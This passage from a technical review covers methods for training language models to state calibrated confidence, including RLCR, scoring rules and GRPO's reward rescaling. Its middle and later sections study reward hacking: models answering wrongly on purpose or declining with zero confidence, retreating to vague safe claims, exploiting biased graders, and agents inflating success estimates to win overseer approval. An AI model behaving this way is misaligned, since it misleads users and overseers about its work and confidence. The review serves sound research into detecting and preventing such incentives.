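Transfer to new subjects was uneven. Training on TriviaQA reduced the model's ECE from 0.448 to 0.115 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. On CommonsenseQA, the ECE stayed at about 0.29, while the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Accuracy and ECE on CommonsenseQA add up to slightly more than 100%, which would be impossible if the model were overconfident at every confidence level. Training on hard trivia had apparently made it underconfident on some easy questions.

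Damani and colleagues tried a similar separation with the Brier score, starting from their flat-reward model and training only the discussion and the confidence. On HotpotQA this gave an ECE of 0.08 but an AUROC of just 0.53. They suggest the starting model may have lost too much variety, and that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may help each other. If so, it's better to train both from the beginning, as RLCR does.

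### The supervised version

Reinforcement learning estimates the value of each confidence level by sampling it and seeing what it earns. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the sampling by computing the average directly. Their method reads off the probability that the model gives to each confidence from 0% to 100%, multiplies it by the Brier penalty for that confidence, and adds up the results:

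loss = Σ (probability of stating c) × (c − correctness)².

The expected loss is linear in the probabilities the model gives to each confidence level, and it is provably smallest when the model puts all its probability on the level nearest to its true chance of being right. The same linearity sharpened GPT-4's answers, but it does no harm here because the model expresses its belief through the number it states, so it should state the best number every time.

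Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, where the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.480 to 0.041. Averaged over HotpotQA and four other datasets, ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral 8B, and only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. The loss is easy to add to ordinary fine-tuning and needs no confidence labels, but computing it requires knowing whether each answer was right.

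### Exams that penalise guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a language model that makes up an answer to a student who guesses in an exam. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. If a right answer earns a point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

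Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Developers who choose models by these scores will favour those that guess, whatever reward they used in training. According to Kalai and colleagues, separate tests for invented facts don't help much as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing.

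They propose to penalise errors and tell the model how large the penalty is. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with chance p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at p = 20% | At p = 70% | At p = 95% |
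|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.20 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.00 | −2.00 | 0.50 |

Some school and university entrance exams have long used penalties of this kind, but stating the threshold is newer. If the test doesn't state the penalty, a cautious model may do best under some penalties and a bold one under others. Once the penalty is stated, answering when p is above t and declining otherwise is best whatever the penalty. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. It doesn't require the model to state probabilities, so it avoids odd replies such as being "1/365 certain" of a date.

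Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call tests with stated penalties "open-rubric evaluations" in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper published in *Nature*. They suggest creating open-rubric versions of existing benchmarks because tests devoted to hallucination rarely appear on leaderboards.

### From thresholds to RLCR

A short calculation connects this quiz to RLCR. Suppose a model states a confidence c once, and a program then takes the quiz for it at every threshold. The program submits the answer when t is below c and "I don't know" when t is above c. It weights the score at each threshold by 2(1 − t). These weights favour low thresholds and add up to 1, so the result is the average score when the examiner draws the threshold at random with those odds. A right answer earns

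∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) · 1 dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²,

and a wrong one earns

−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) · t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c².

These are exactly the two payments in RLCR.

The quiz gives a second way to see why RLCR works. If a model overstates its confidence, the program submits its answer at some thresholds where the expected score is negative. If the model understates its confidence, the program withholds the answer at some thresholds where the expected score is positive. A more likely answer does at least as well as a less likely one at every threshold, so it must do better on average.

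A single threshold isn't enough to teach a model to state its confidence. If the threshold is fixed at 50%, a model gets no extra reward for distinguishing a 55% chance of being right from a 95% chance. The accept-or-reject label in LACIE has the same limitation. Damani and colleagues trained a model that received a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 0.5 from each reward and doubling the result gives the scoring in Kalai and colleagues' quiz at a threshold of 50%. When the researchers told this model not to decline and asked for its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times that of RLCR.

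Weighting all thresholds equally would also make honest confidence strictly best. A right answer would then score c, and a wrong one would score c + log(1 − c). The score for a wrong answer would have no lower limit, because the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without bound as t approaches 1. The factor 2(1 − t) limits the loss for a confident error to 1 point.

### Choosing among proper scoring rules

With the weight included, the quiz at threshold t scores a right answer 2(1 − t) and a wrong one −2t. A developer can weight some thresholds more than others and still have a proper scoring rule. In theory the choice of weights doesn't affect a model that has found the best policy, but it can greatly affect training.

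Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested this on news events. They gave the open model GPT-OSS-120B questions such as whether a certain candidate would win an election, along with articles published before a cutoff date. They trained it on 7,076 questions with known outcomes and tested it on 965 others. In forecasting, the question fixes the event, so a model can't pick an event it knows won't happen. A scoring rule is therefore safe without a correctness term.

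They compared five strictly proper rules: the log, Brier and spherical scores, and two rules that weight the thresholds unequally. One of these two puts most weight on thresholds around 20%, and the other on thresholds near 50%. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(c² + (1 − c)²).

| Training reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Average response length in tokens |
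|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| More weight on low thresholds | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| More weight near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

About 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have had a Brier score of 0.204. The models trained with the five scoring rules all did significantly better than the original model. The one trained with the log score was the best calibrated, and the one trained with the Brier score was best at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

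The rule centred on 50% did worst, probably because it gives a model almost no reward for distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% chance, and many news events are that unlikely. Less than 1% of its weight lies below 20% or above 80%, so it is close to the zero-one rule, which scores a forecast only by whether it is on the correct side of 50%.

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how much of each improvement came from less bias, better use of information and less random variation between forecasts. The log score mainly reduced bias and random variation, while the Brier score mainly improved the use of information. This difference persisted when they repeated the two runs with three random seeds, but the small gaps in overall performance did not reliably recur. They ran the other rules only once, with the same settings for all, so the table doesn't support a general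 ranking. The models also wrote responses of very different lengths, which may explain some of the differences.

### How the training algorithm can undo the rule

A proper reward can lose its effect when the training algorithm rescales it. Standard GRPO takes the rewards for several responses to the same question, subtracts their mean from each, and divides by their standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues leave out the division because it changes the relative size of the scoring rule's rewards from question to question.

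With two responses, the division makes the algorithm behave like the decisive rater in the earlier example, who compared reports of 70% and 100% when the true chance was 70%. The 100% report wins narrowly 70% of the time and loses heavily the other 30%, but after the division a narrow win counts as much as a heavy loss, so even a strictly proper reward trains the model to exaggerate. Damani and colleagues also leave out the division.

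Both groups also omit the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, training balances honest reporting against staying close to the starting model. Stating 80% when the honest answer is 70% lowers the expected Brier reward by only 0.01. At the penalty strength of 0.1 used in earlier examples, the ideal solution would therefore raise the odds of stating 70% rather than 80% by only about 11%, so a model that habitually stated 80% would mostly continue to do so.

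### Several answers and longer texts

All these experiments attach one confidence to one short answer, except for the lists in QAMPARI. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to several answers at once. The model gives a fixed number of different answers, each with its own confidence. Its reward is one point for each right answer, minus the average Brier penalty. In one example, a patient has a fever and is coughing blood, and the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%.

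Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in this way on 25,000 medical cases. When it had to give three diagnoses, an average of 0.77 were right, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained with ordinary RLCR. It also used less than half as many tokens. But its first diagnosis was right less often, in 43% of cases compared with 55%. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the average number of right answers rose from 0.22 to 0.27, and the first answer was no less accurate. They report that the combined confidence of a set of answers also became better calibrated.

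A biography or report needs confidence stated for smaller units than the whole text. Kalai and colleagues note that any text containing a falsehood could count as an error, but that counting the errors in it would be more natural. If a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, it has a 36% chance of containing no errors. Stating 36% confidence at the end would be honest, but it would barely help a reader decide which claims to check.

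The obvious extension is to have the model state a confidence for each sentence and apply the Brier score to each. The mathematics carries over, since a sentence that is either true or false can be scored like a short answer. But the program then has to judge whether every sentence is true, including those that no answer key anticipated. The developer also has to decide how to combine the scores. Adding up the RLCR rewards encourages padding, because every obvious truth earns almost a full point. If the developer averages them instead, the model does best by making only the claim it is surest of.

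Even short answers need a reliable test of correctness. Damani and colleagues required an exact match on HotpotQA, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues accepted an answer on TriviaQA if its words overlapped enough with the answer key. A model trained on rewards from such tests learns to predict the chance that the grading program will accept its answer, which is close to the chance of being right only if the program rarely makes mistakes.

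Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a language model acting as a judge, or a reward model trained on human preferences, could decide whether an answer is right when there is no answer key. That would bring back the problems of raters who can't check the answer. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the judge accepts every right answer and 65% of wrong ones, which is about the rate at which Wen and colleagues' raters accepted wrong answers about passages after RLHF. The judge will then accept the answer 86% of the time, so a strictly proper scoring rule applied to its verdicts will give the model the highest expected score for stating 86% confidence instead of the correct 60%.

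## How models game rewards for calibrated confidence

A language model can make its own results predictable because it chooses the answers it rates its confidence in, whereas a weather forecaster can't choose whether it rains. The model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, or by making only claims so safe that 100% confidence is honest.

Tan and colleagues studied the first of these, which they call confidence reward hacking. A model does this when it answers wrongly on purpose, or declines to answer, because failing while stating near-zero confidence earns more reward than an honest attempt. They worked out which rewards create this incentive, then trained small models to see whether the models would act on it.

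### Why a deliberate error can pay

RLCR's reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty, and its proof rules out deliberate errors. Doubling the penalty brings them back. A right answer then earns 1 − 2(1 − c)² and a wrong one −2c². If the model honestly states its chance c of being right, it expects

c − 2c(1 − c)² − 2(1 − c)c² = c(2c − 1).

This is negative whenever c is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving one on any question it would probably get wrong.

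The doubled reward is still strictly proper in one sense, because reporting honest confidence is still best for any given answer. The problem arises when the model chooses between answers. The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt under five rewards, all of which give 0 for a deliberate error.

| Reward | 20% chance of being right | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
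| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.30 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| Brier reward alone | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| Log score alone | −0.50 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.50 |

If the reward is correctness plus the log score, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than a deliberate error only when the model has more than about a 65% chance of being right. If the reward is either scoring rule alone, a deliberate error has the higher expected reward unless the model is certain to be right.

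### Which rewards are safe

Tan and colleagues require three things of a reward that a model can't game in this way:

1. **Interpretability.** The reward for a right answer rises with stated confidence, and the reward for a wrong answer falls.
2. **Proper scoring.** For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when stated confidence equals the chance of being right.
3. **Best effort.** The expected reward for an honest report rises with the chance of being right.

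As noted in the opening section, the first condition follows from the second, so the new requirement is best effort. This requirement matters because a model can lower its chance of being right to any level below its best by mixing real attempts with gibberish. If some lower chance earned more reward, the model would have an incentive to give worse answers.

Their theorem turns these conditions into a simple test. As in the opening section, let R₁(c) and R₀(c) be the rewards for right and wrong answers. Proper scoring requires their slopes to balance in the ratio derived there, with R₁ never falling and R₀ never rising. When the slopes balance, the honest expected reward changes with c at the rate

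R₁(c) − R₀(c).

This gap is smallest at zero confidence, because R₁ rises from there and R₀ falls, so it's enough to check that point. If a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one when both are stated with zero confidence, the model has an incentive to give its best answer at every confidence level.

If the reward is correctness minus k times the Brier penalty, a right answer given with zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0. The reward is therefore safe only if k is at most 1, since above that the wrong answer earns more. RLCR uses k = 1, which is the limit. The log score is unsafe at any weight, because the reward for a right answer falls toward minus infinity as the stated confidence approaches zero. A flat reward for correctness is safe but not strictly proper.

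Tan and colleagues also prove that every smooth, safe reward is a version of the quiz with confidence thresholds described earlier. A developer can choose any weights for the thresholds and add a fixed amount to the reward for right answers and a fixed amount to the reward for wrong answers, as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second.

The unsafe rewards also resemble a quiz in which declining to answer can be the best choice. With a weight of k above 1 on the Brier penalty, the expected reward for honestly stating confidence c is c(1 − k + kc), which is positive only when c exceeds (k − 1)/k. Doubling the penalty makes declining best below 50% confidence, and multiplying it by ten makes declining best below 90%. Some developers may want this, and Tan and colleagues accept that in some applications a model should decline rather than speculate. But a model that declines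 most questions gets little practice at answering them.

### What models did in training

In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for 500 steps under each reward. One dataset was a version of HotpotQA like the one used for RLCR. Its "easy" questions came with both relevant paragraphs, "medium" questions were missing one, and "hard" questions were missing both. These are the accuracies after training.

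| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier reward alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

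The results match the theory's predictions. Scoring confidence alone made the model's accuracy collapse, including on the other three datasets. The doubled Brier penalty reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, while the single penalty barely reduced it.

The researchers picked three questions to illustrate the model's behaviour under the doubled penalty, with eight responses to each from the last training step. On one question, the model named the same television company every time and stated 60% or 70% confidence. On another, it gave up in six responses, with replies such as "Unknown" and a confidence of 0, and guessed "Hog" in the other two. On the third, it gave up all eight times.

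Two other small models trained with the doubled penalty also declined to answer harder questions more often. A language model judged how often they declined. Qwen3-4B declined 3% of easy questions, 32% of medium ones and 53% of hard ones, compared with 0.2%, 2% and 6% after training on correctness alone. Gemma 4 E2B declined 11%, 50% and 67% with the doubled penalty.

Tan and colleagues point out that a model may give up on only some questions while its overall accuracy still rises during training, so a developer could easily miss the problem. Splitting the results by difficulty, as they did, reveals it.

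The incentive doesn't always predict whether a model will game the reward, though. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the doubled penalty drove Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy to almost zero even on the easiest third, where training on correctness alone reached 53%. On BigMath, an easier set, accuracy on the hardest third was 32% with either reward, although many of those questions must have fallen below the 50% threshold. Qwen3-4B didn't game either unsafe reward on DeepMath. Gemma's accuracy didn't drop with correctness plus the log score, which should have given it a stronger incentive to game than the doubled Brier penalty did. Chance early in training may decide some of these cases, since a model that stops attempting problems too soon can't learn to solve those within its reach, but the researchers leave the question open.

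Even RLCR gives a model little incentive to work on questions it can barely answer. After training with the single Brier penalty, Qwen3-4B still declined 25% of hard questions, compared with 27% before training.

### Clipping the log score

The log score is safe to use if the stated confidence has a lower limit and the score has a small enough weight. In these experiments the model stated a whole number from 0 to 100, and the program converted it to a confidence between 0.5% and 99.5%. With a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19, a right answer at the lowest confidence earns 1 + 0.19 × ln(1/202) = 0. A wrong answer at that confidence also earns about 0, so the model gains nothing by failing on purpose. The model trained this way was as accurate as the one trained on correctness alone.

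Limiting confidence isn't enough by itself. The runs with the full log score had the same limit, but a right answer at the lowest confidence earned −4.3, and accuracy collapsed. *Rewarding Doubt* could use a clipped log score at full weight because it held the answer fixed.

### Leaning towards over- or underconfidence

Safe rewards differ in how they penalise mistakes in stated confidence. The Brier penalty treats overstating and understating alike. Tan and colleagues arrange other safe rewards on a spectrum around it, and moving along this spectrum amounts to shifting the weights in the threshold quiz. At the overconfident end, almost all the weight is on very low thresholds, so even a large exaggeration crosses few thresholds that carry much weight. At the other end, all thresholds have equal weight.

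These are the expected losses for a model that has a 70% chance of being right and misstates it by 20 percentage points. The parameter k sets how biased a reward is.

| Reward | Loss from saying 90% | Loss from saying 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Leans overconfident, k = 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Leans overconfident, k = 4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Leans underconfident, k = 4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
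| All thresholds equal | 0.130 | 0.047 |

An ideal forecaster would state 70% under every one of these rewards, even if it were unsure of its own chances, because the expected reward depends only on the average of the chances it considers possible. The rewards' asymmetry matters when imperfect training leaves the model's reports off target, because errors in one direction reduce the expected reward more than errors in the other.

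The trained models' confidence was generally biased in the direction the theory suggests. Models trained with rewards from the overconfident end were more overconfident, and those trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident. Qwen3-4B on DeepMath was an exception, but its results there are hard to interpret because more than half of its responses broke the required format under several rewards.

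Leaning towards underconfidence also lowered accuracy. On DeepMath's easy questions, Qwen2.5-3B reached 33% accuracy with the equal-threshold reward and 51% with the single Brier penalty, though both rewards are safe. Tan and colleagues suggest that a severe penalty for overconfidence slows learning. Early in training, low-confidence responses get the highest rewards but are less often right, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from.

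### Rewards that the training algorithm rescales

Training can go wrong even when the reward is proper. Experiments have shown that the training algorithm can distort a proper reward and that a model may rarely try the right confidence levels. The later arguments about mistaken graders and vague claims rest on the formulas rather than on experiments.

The distortion comes from GRPO's division of rewards by their standard deviation, described in the previous section. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) first trained a toy model, using the log score as the reward, to forecast yes-or-no events in 20 categories, each with its own true frequency. The model could choose any probability from 1% to 99%. With the division, it learned to forecast 1% for every category with a true frequency below 50% and 99% for every category above it, whereas without the division it learned the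 true frequencies almost exactly.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on real biology experiments. The model had to give the probability that turning down one gene in a cell would strongly affect a certain pattern of activity in other genes.

| Algorithm | ECE, toy model | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
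| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy, which here means being on the correct side of 50%, was almost the same for all three, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed a problem.

A short calculation shows why the toy model went to extremes. GRPO compares several forecasts of the same event, and they all share its outcome. Suppose the forecasts cluster around c and the reward is the Brier score. If the event happens, the scores spread out in proportion to 2(1 − c), the slope of the reward at that point. If it doesn't, they spread out in proportion to 2c. Dividing by the spread cancels both slopes. A slightly higher forecast now gains as much when the event happens as it loses when it doesn't, so if the event has chance p, the average push towards higher forecasts is proportional to

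p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

Training therefore pushes the forecast up whenever the event is more likely than not, however high the forecast already is. The same cancellation occurs with any smooth, strictly proper rule, leaving the same incentive as scoring by the absolute gap between forecast and outcome. In simulations, Bereket and Leskovec found a matching bias, which was negligible while forecasts were spread evenly and grew as they concentrated.

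They analysed the Brier score but trained models only with the log score. They also studied forecasts of outside events rather than a model's confidence in its own answers. When a model rates its own answers, some responses in a group may be right and others wrong, and all share one divisor, so the cancellation is less complete. The cancellation should return when a model gives the same answer every time. Tan and colleagues left out the division for this reason.

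### Confidence that settles on a few values

Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three open models on a set of mathematics problems. Each model usually stated one of a few high confidence values, whether its answer was right or wrong. Fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%.

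They then trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR. Its ECE fell, but the number of different confidence values it produced for each question stayed low. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier benchmark MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

They also prove why such habits are hard to break. A model chooses each confidence value with some probability, and training adjusts the value's score inside the network (its logit) in proportion to

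probability of stating the value × (its expected reward − the current average reward).

Training therefore barely reinforces a value that the model almost never states, however well that value would score. Suppose a model states 95% in 99 of every 100 responses and 60% in the other, when 60% is the calibrated figure. The Brier reward then pushes it towards 60% about 25 times more weakly than if it stated the two values equally often. If training compares eight responses per question, 92% of the groups contain no response that states 60%.

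In some of Tan and colleagues' runs, including one with the RLCR reward, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence stayed near 10% for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. In one response, the model explained that a source directly supported its answer, then stated a confidence of 10. It had probably mistaken the scale of 0 to 100 for one of 0 to 10. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 10% instead of 60% cuts the expected RLCR reward from 0.36 to 0.11, but training didn't correct the error. Most reruns from the same starting model didn't have the problem, and the researchers used those for their main results.

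In both cases the model would earn more by stating honest confidence, so it isn't exploiting the reward. Wang and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning so that it states a wider range of confidence levels. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all 50 is 60%. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of responses for each target. The model learns confidence from all of these responses, but reasoning only from the right ones.

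This improved all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. The table shows RLCR's averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others.

| Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.344 | 0.72 | 0.469 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.82 | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.86 | 0.182 | 0.71 |

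RLCR without the fine-tuning also raised AUROC on the mathematics benchmarks by ten points, although the researchers report that AUROC didn't improve during the training run. So the narrow range of values limits what the model can learn from the reward but doesn't prevent learning. Some of the concentration may also come from the training algorithm, which Wang and colleagues describe as including the division by the standard deviation. By the calculation above, this division can itself push confidence towards the extremes.

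### Graders that make mistakes

Tan and colleagues list grading errors as a limitation because such errors can distort the confidence a model learns to state. They removed yes-or-no questions from DeepMath partly because a program can't reliably check the proofs these questions call for, and if only the answer is graded, a lucky guess counts as understanding.

Random grading errors do fairly little harm. If the grader reverses 5% of its verdicts regardless of the answer, an answer with chance p of being right has a chance of 0.05 + 0.9p of passing. The model then does best to report that figure, so its stated confidence stays between 5% and 95%. The answer most likely to be right is still most likely to pass, so the model has no reason to change its answers.

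Grading errors that favour some answers are worse, because they also affect which answer the model gives. Damani and colleagues proved that RLCR gives the highest expected reward to the answer most likely to be graded correct. For example, a plain answer might have an 80% chance of being right and pass only when it is right. A more elaborate answer might have a 60% chance of being right but also pass three times in four when it is wrong. The elaborate answer would then have a 90% chance of passing, so RLCR favours it.

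| | Chance of being right | Chance of passing | Expected RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
| Elaborate answer | 60% | 90% | 0.81 |

The model maximises its reward by giving the elaborate answer and stating 90% confidence. This makes it less accurate and 30 points overconfident, much as a bonus for approval would. If the developer measures ECE with the same grader, the model looks perfectly calibrated. Only a more reliable check on a sample of answers would reveal the problem.

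### Claims that are safe to be sure of

A model can also make its accuracy easier to predict by saying only what it is certain to get right. Suppose someone asks about a scientist's life. The model could give the year of birth with a 60% chance of being right, give the decade with a 95% chance, or say that the scientist was born in the twentieth century, which is certain. If the model reports its confidence honestly and the grader checks only whether the statement is true, the expected RLCR rewards are 0.36, 0.90 and 1.00, so the least informative statement gets the highest reward.

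No other safe reward solves this, because the best-effort condition itself creates the incentive. The expected reward has to rise with the chance of being right in order to discourage deliberate errors. When the model can choose what to claim, the same reward favours the claim most likely to be right.

For short questions, the answer key usually stops a model from gaming the reward with vague answers, since a grader looking for a year would reject "the twentieth century". The danger is greater in biographies, reports and advice, where the model selects which facts to include and how specific to make them.

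A developer could fix the questions in advance, as forecasting tournaments do, or reward informative claims more. Tan and colleagues prove that multiplying a safe reward by a positive number leaves it safe, so weighting each claim by its usefulness would preserve the incentive to state honest confidence in it. In the example, naming the year would have to count at least 2.8 times as much as naming the century for the model to do better by risking the year. The right weight depends on what the reader needs the date for, and a program that checks only whether a statement is true has no information about that.

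## Paying for accuracy and approval at once

A program that checks whether a statement is true doesn't measure whether it is useful, but human raters can often judge this. A developer might therefore combine a preference reward, to make answers useful, with a proper scoring rule, to keep their stated confidence honest. But reward models often favour high stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. The language model then maximises its total reward by overstating its confidence up to the point where further overstatement would lose more in accuracy score than it gained in preference reward.

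### A forecaster with a stake in the decision

Boutilier (2011) analysed this conflict for human forecasters in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. In the paper's example, a small-town mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, and asks a forecaster who is related to the hall's owner for the chance of rain. Suppose the mayor pays an ordinary Brier reward and rents the hall if the forecast is above some threshold. A forecaster whose belief is just below the threshold can report a number just above it and lose almost no expected reward, and the owner gets the booking.

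In Boutilier's solution, the mayor pays a proper score minus whatever the chosen venue is worth to the forecaster, who then gains nothing by influencing the choice. Boutilier proves that every proper payment scheme in this setting has this form. The mayor doesn't have to reveal the threshold in advance, but does have to know how much the booking matters to the forecaster.

### How far the best report moves

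Suppose a model believes its answer has a chance p of being right and states confidence c. The developer gives the Brier reward a weight of β, and approval rises in a straight line with stated confidence, at rate γ. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on c, the expected reward is

−β(c − p)² + γc.

Its slope is −2β(c − p) + γ, which is zero at

c = p + γ/(2β).

With γ = 0.2 and β = 1, the best report is 10 percentage points above the model's belief. A model that believes 70% says 80%, which lowers its expected Brier reward by 0.01 and raises its approval reward by 0.02. A reader who knows the two weights can subtract the 10 points to recover the belief, except when the model says 100%, because it gives that report for every belief from 90% upwards.

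Under the log score, by contrast, the same approval raises the best report by 5 percentage points at a belief of 50% but by only 1.5 at 90%, because the penalty for overstating grows steeply near certainty. Different beliefs still produce different reports, so a reader who knows the weights can work out the belief from the report.

Now suppose approval adds 0.04 to the reward when a model states at least 80% confidence, again with β = 1. If the model believes the probability is p, stating 80% instead lowers its expected Brier reward by (0.8 − p)². Overstating its confidence therefore increases its total expected reward when p is between 60% and 80%.

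| Belief | Cost of saying 80% | Prize | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 55% |
| 65% | 0.0225 | 0.04 | 80% |
| 75% | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 80% |
| 85% | no need | 0.04 | 85% |

Everyone with a belief between 60% and 80% says 80%. If those beliefs are evenly spread, the answers are right 70% of the time, but subtracting from the stated 80% can't show which answers had a 62% chance of being right and which had a 78% chance.

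Adding a second reward preserves the incentive to state confidence honestly if that reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, like the reward for correctness that Damani and colleagues add to the Brier score. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) combines the same two rewards for agents that call tools, but gives the Brier term a weight of one third so that right answers score clearly higher than wrong ones. Even rewards based on confidence thresholds can preserve this incentive if they penalize errors, and *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also derives the RLCR formula from such thresholds.

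A proper preference reward would do no harm either, because adding a proper rule to a strictly proper one gives a strictly proper rule. But a preference reward isn't necessarily proper just because raters check the answers. Suppose it adds 0.2 times the stated confidence when the answer is right and subtracts the same amount when it is wrong. If this is added to the Brier reward with β = 1, a model that is 70% sure of an answer does best by reporting 74%, and one that is 30% sure does best by reporting 26%. The model exaggerates in both directions, as contestants do in forecasting contests where only the winner gets a prize.

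### Approving the right proposals with inflated numbers

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) keeps Boutilier's two rewards but removes the deduction. An AI agent asks permission to act without human review and states its chance of success. A strictly proper score rewards it for accuracy, and it also benefits from approval. The overseer can choose which reports to approve, but can't change the score or deduct anything for approval.

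Suppose a successful action is worth 2 to the overseer, a failed one is worth −3, and refusing is worth 0. The overseer breaks even at a 60% chance of success, and would ideally approve every proposal above 60% and none below.

A linear rule can't do that. The chance of approval must stay between 0 and 1 for every report, so the steepest line approves a report of 50% half the time and a report of 100% every time. With a prize of 0.04, this line inflates Brier-scored reports by 2 points, or by less where they reach the 100% limit. The overseer then approves 52% of the proposals with a 50% chance of success, all of which it should reject, and 72% of those with a 70% chance, all of which it should approve. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the best approval rule is never linear under any strictly proper score, provided that the prize isn't too large and some proposals lie on each side of the break-even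 point. The overseer's best rule therefore gives the agent a reason to inflate its reports.

An overseer who expects the inflation can still make the right decisions. Setting the bar at 60% would be a mistake, because agents with beliefs from 40% upwards would claim 60% and pass. The overseer should instead find the report that an agent at the break-even point would only just be willing to make. Under the Brier score this is

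break-even chance + √(prize/β),

or 60% + 20 points = 80%. With the bar at 80%, an agent with a 61% chance claims 80% and passes, while one with a 59% chance would lose more in score than approval is worth, so it reports 59% and fails. These are exactly the decisions that an overseer who could see every belief would make.

The bar depends on the scoring rule but not on how many good and bad proposals there are. Lovén and Tarkoma put the bar at 73% for the same prize under the log score. An overseer who used 80% under the log score would turn away agents with beliefs between 60% and about 68%.

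The bar can be gradual instead of a sudden cut-off. In the Brier example, the chance of approval can rise steadily from zero at a report of 70% to certainty at 80%, and every agent still ends up on the correct side of the bar. A gentler slope causes some errors, but if it falls short of the required slope by only a small fraction, the errors are few and the overseer's loss grows with the cube of that fraction.

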